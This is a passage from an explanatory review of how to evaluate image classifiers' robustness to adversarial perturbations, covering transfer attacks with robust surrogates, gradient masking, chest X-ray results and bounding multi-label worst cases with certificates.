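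The choice of surrogate explains some of the gap. When Djilani and colleagues used adversarially trained surrogates instead of ordinary ones, attack success against robust victims rose by an average of about 6.4 percentage points. The Ghost attack, which randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections, rose from 0.5% to 8.2% success against Swin-L. BASES, which queries the victim to reweight its surrogates, rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, success was an average of 35 points lower with the robust surrogates. Gradient measurements on 1,000 images were consistent with this pattern, as robust models' gradients aligned better with those of other robust models, even across architectures. The adversarially trained victim in the GAMA experiments faced only ordinary surrogates, so its steady accuracy may partly reflect the mismatch between surrogate and victim.

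Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness to AutoAttack is a reasonable guide to robustness against black-box attacks. One of their victim models is a partial exception. It combines a robust model with an ordinary one and ranks second on the white-box leaderboard they used, but several transfer attacks succeeded against it more often than against much older defences. They suspect that its ordinary component shares weaknesses with ordinary surrogates. A white-box ranking can therefore miss differences in robustness to black-box attacks.

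The published results discussed here include no comparable benchmark of hardened multi-label models, so these percentages do not predict results for a multi-label system. The same reasoning still applies, though, so multi-label models should probably be tested with both ordinary and hardened surrogates that share the victim's labels.

A transferred perturbation sometimes does more harm than a white-box one. When this happens, the white-box attack has failed to find the worst perturbation within the budget, because an attacker with full access could use the transferred perturbation too. The attack may have taken too few steps, or the model's gradients may point in unhelpful directions, a problem called gradient masking. According to Djilani and colleagues, Papernot and colleagues found that adversarial training with very small perturbations produced gradient masking, and that a transfer attack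 with twice the budget got around it.

On chest X-rays, one-step perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 hurt the hardened model slightly more than one-step perturbations from its own gradients, lowering its AUC to 0.840 rather than 0.858. White-box PGD lowered it further, to 0.807, so the gradients were still useful over several steps. The momentum perturbations from the same ResNet-50 are more troubling, because they lowered the AUC to 0.804, the same as the strongest white-box attack. By contrast, against the three ImageNet victims in the table, AutoAttack succeeded at least 15 times as often as any transfer-only attack from an ordinary surrogate. The near-tie on X-rays suggests that Rao and colleagues hadn't found the hardened model's worst case, although their paper gives no margins of error for such small differences.

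Plotting attack success against the perturbation budget is another way to check an attack. A larger budget includes every smaller perturbation, so the best possible attack can't get weaker as the budget grows. In the tests by Rao and colleagues on an undefended DenseNet-121, the AUC under white-box PGD began to rise again at a budget of about 0.3. They conclude that oversized perturbations damage an attack's performance. That is true of the attacks they ran, but the rise shows a flaw in those attacks and isn't evidence that the model is robust. A tester who sees such a rise should keep the more damaging result from the smaller budget.

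When testers combine several attacks on a multi-label model, they should record for each image the largest number of wrong labels under any one perturbation, whether it came from the model's own gradients, a surrogate or a query attack. For example, if one perturbation flips labels 1 and 2 and another flips label 3, the image's attackability is at least two. Counting all three would require a single perturbation that flips them together.

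The number of labels an attack makes wrong is only a lower limit on the worst case, since a better attack may exist. Certificates for individual labels give an upper limit. Suppose an attack makes three of an image's 20 labels wrong, and certificates for the same smoothed model and budget protect 14 correct labels. The worst case for that image is then between three and six wrong labels.
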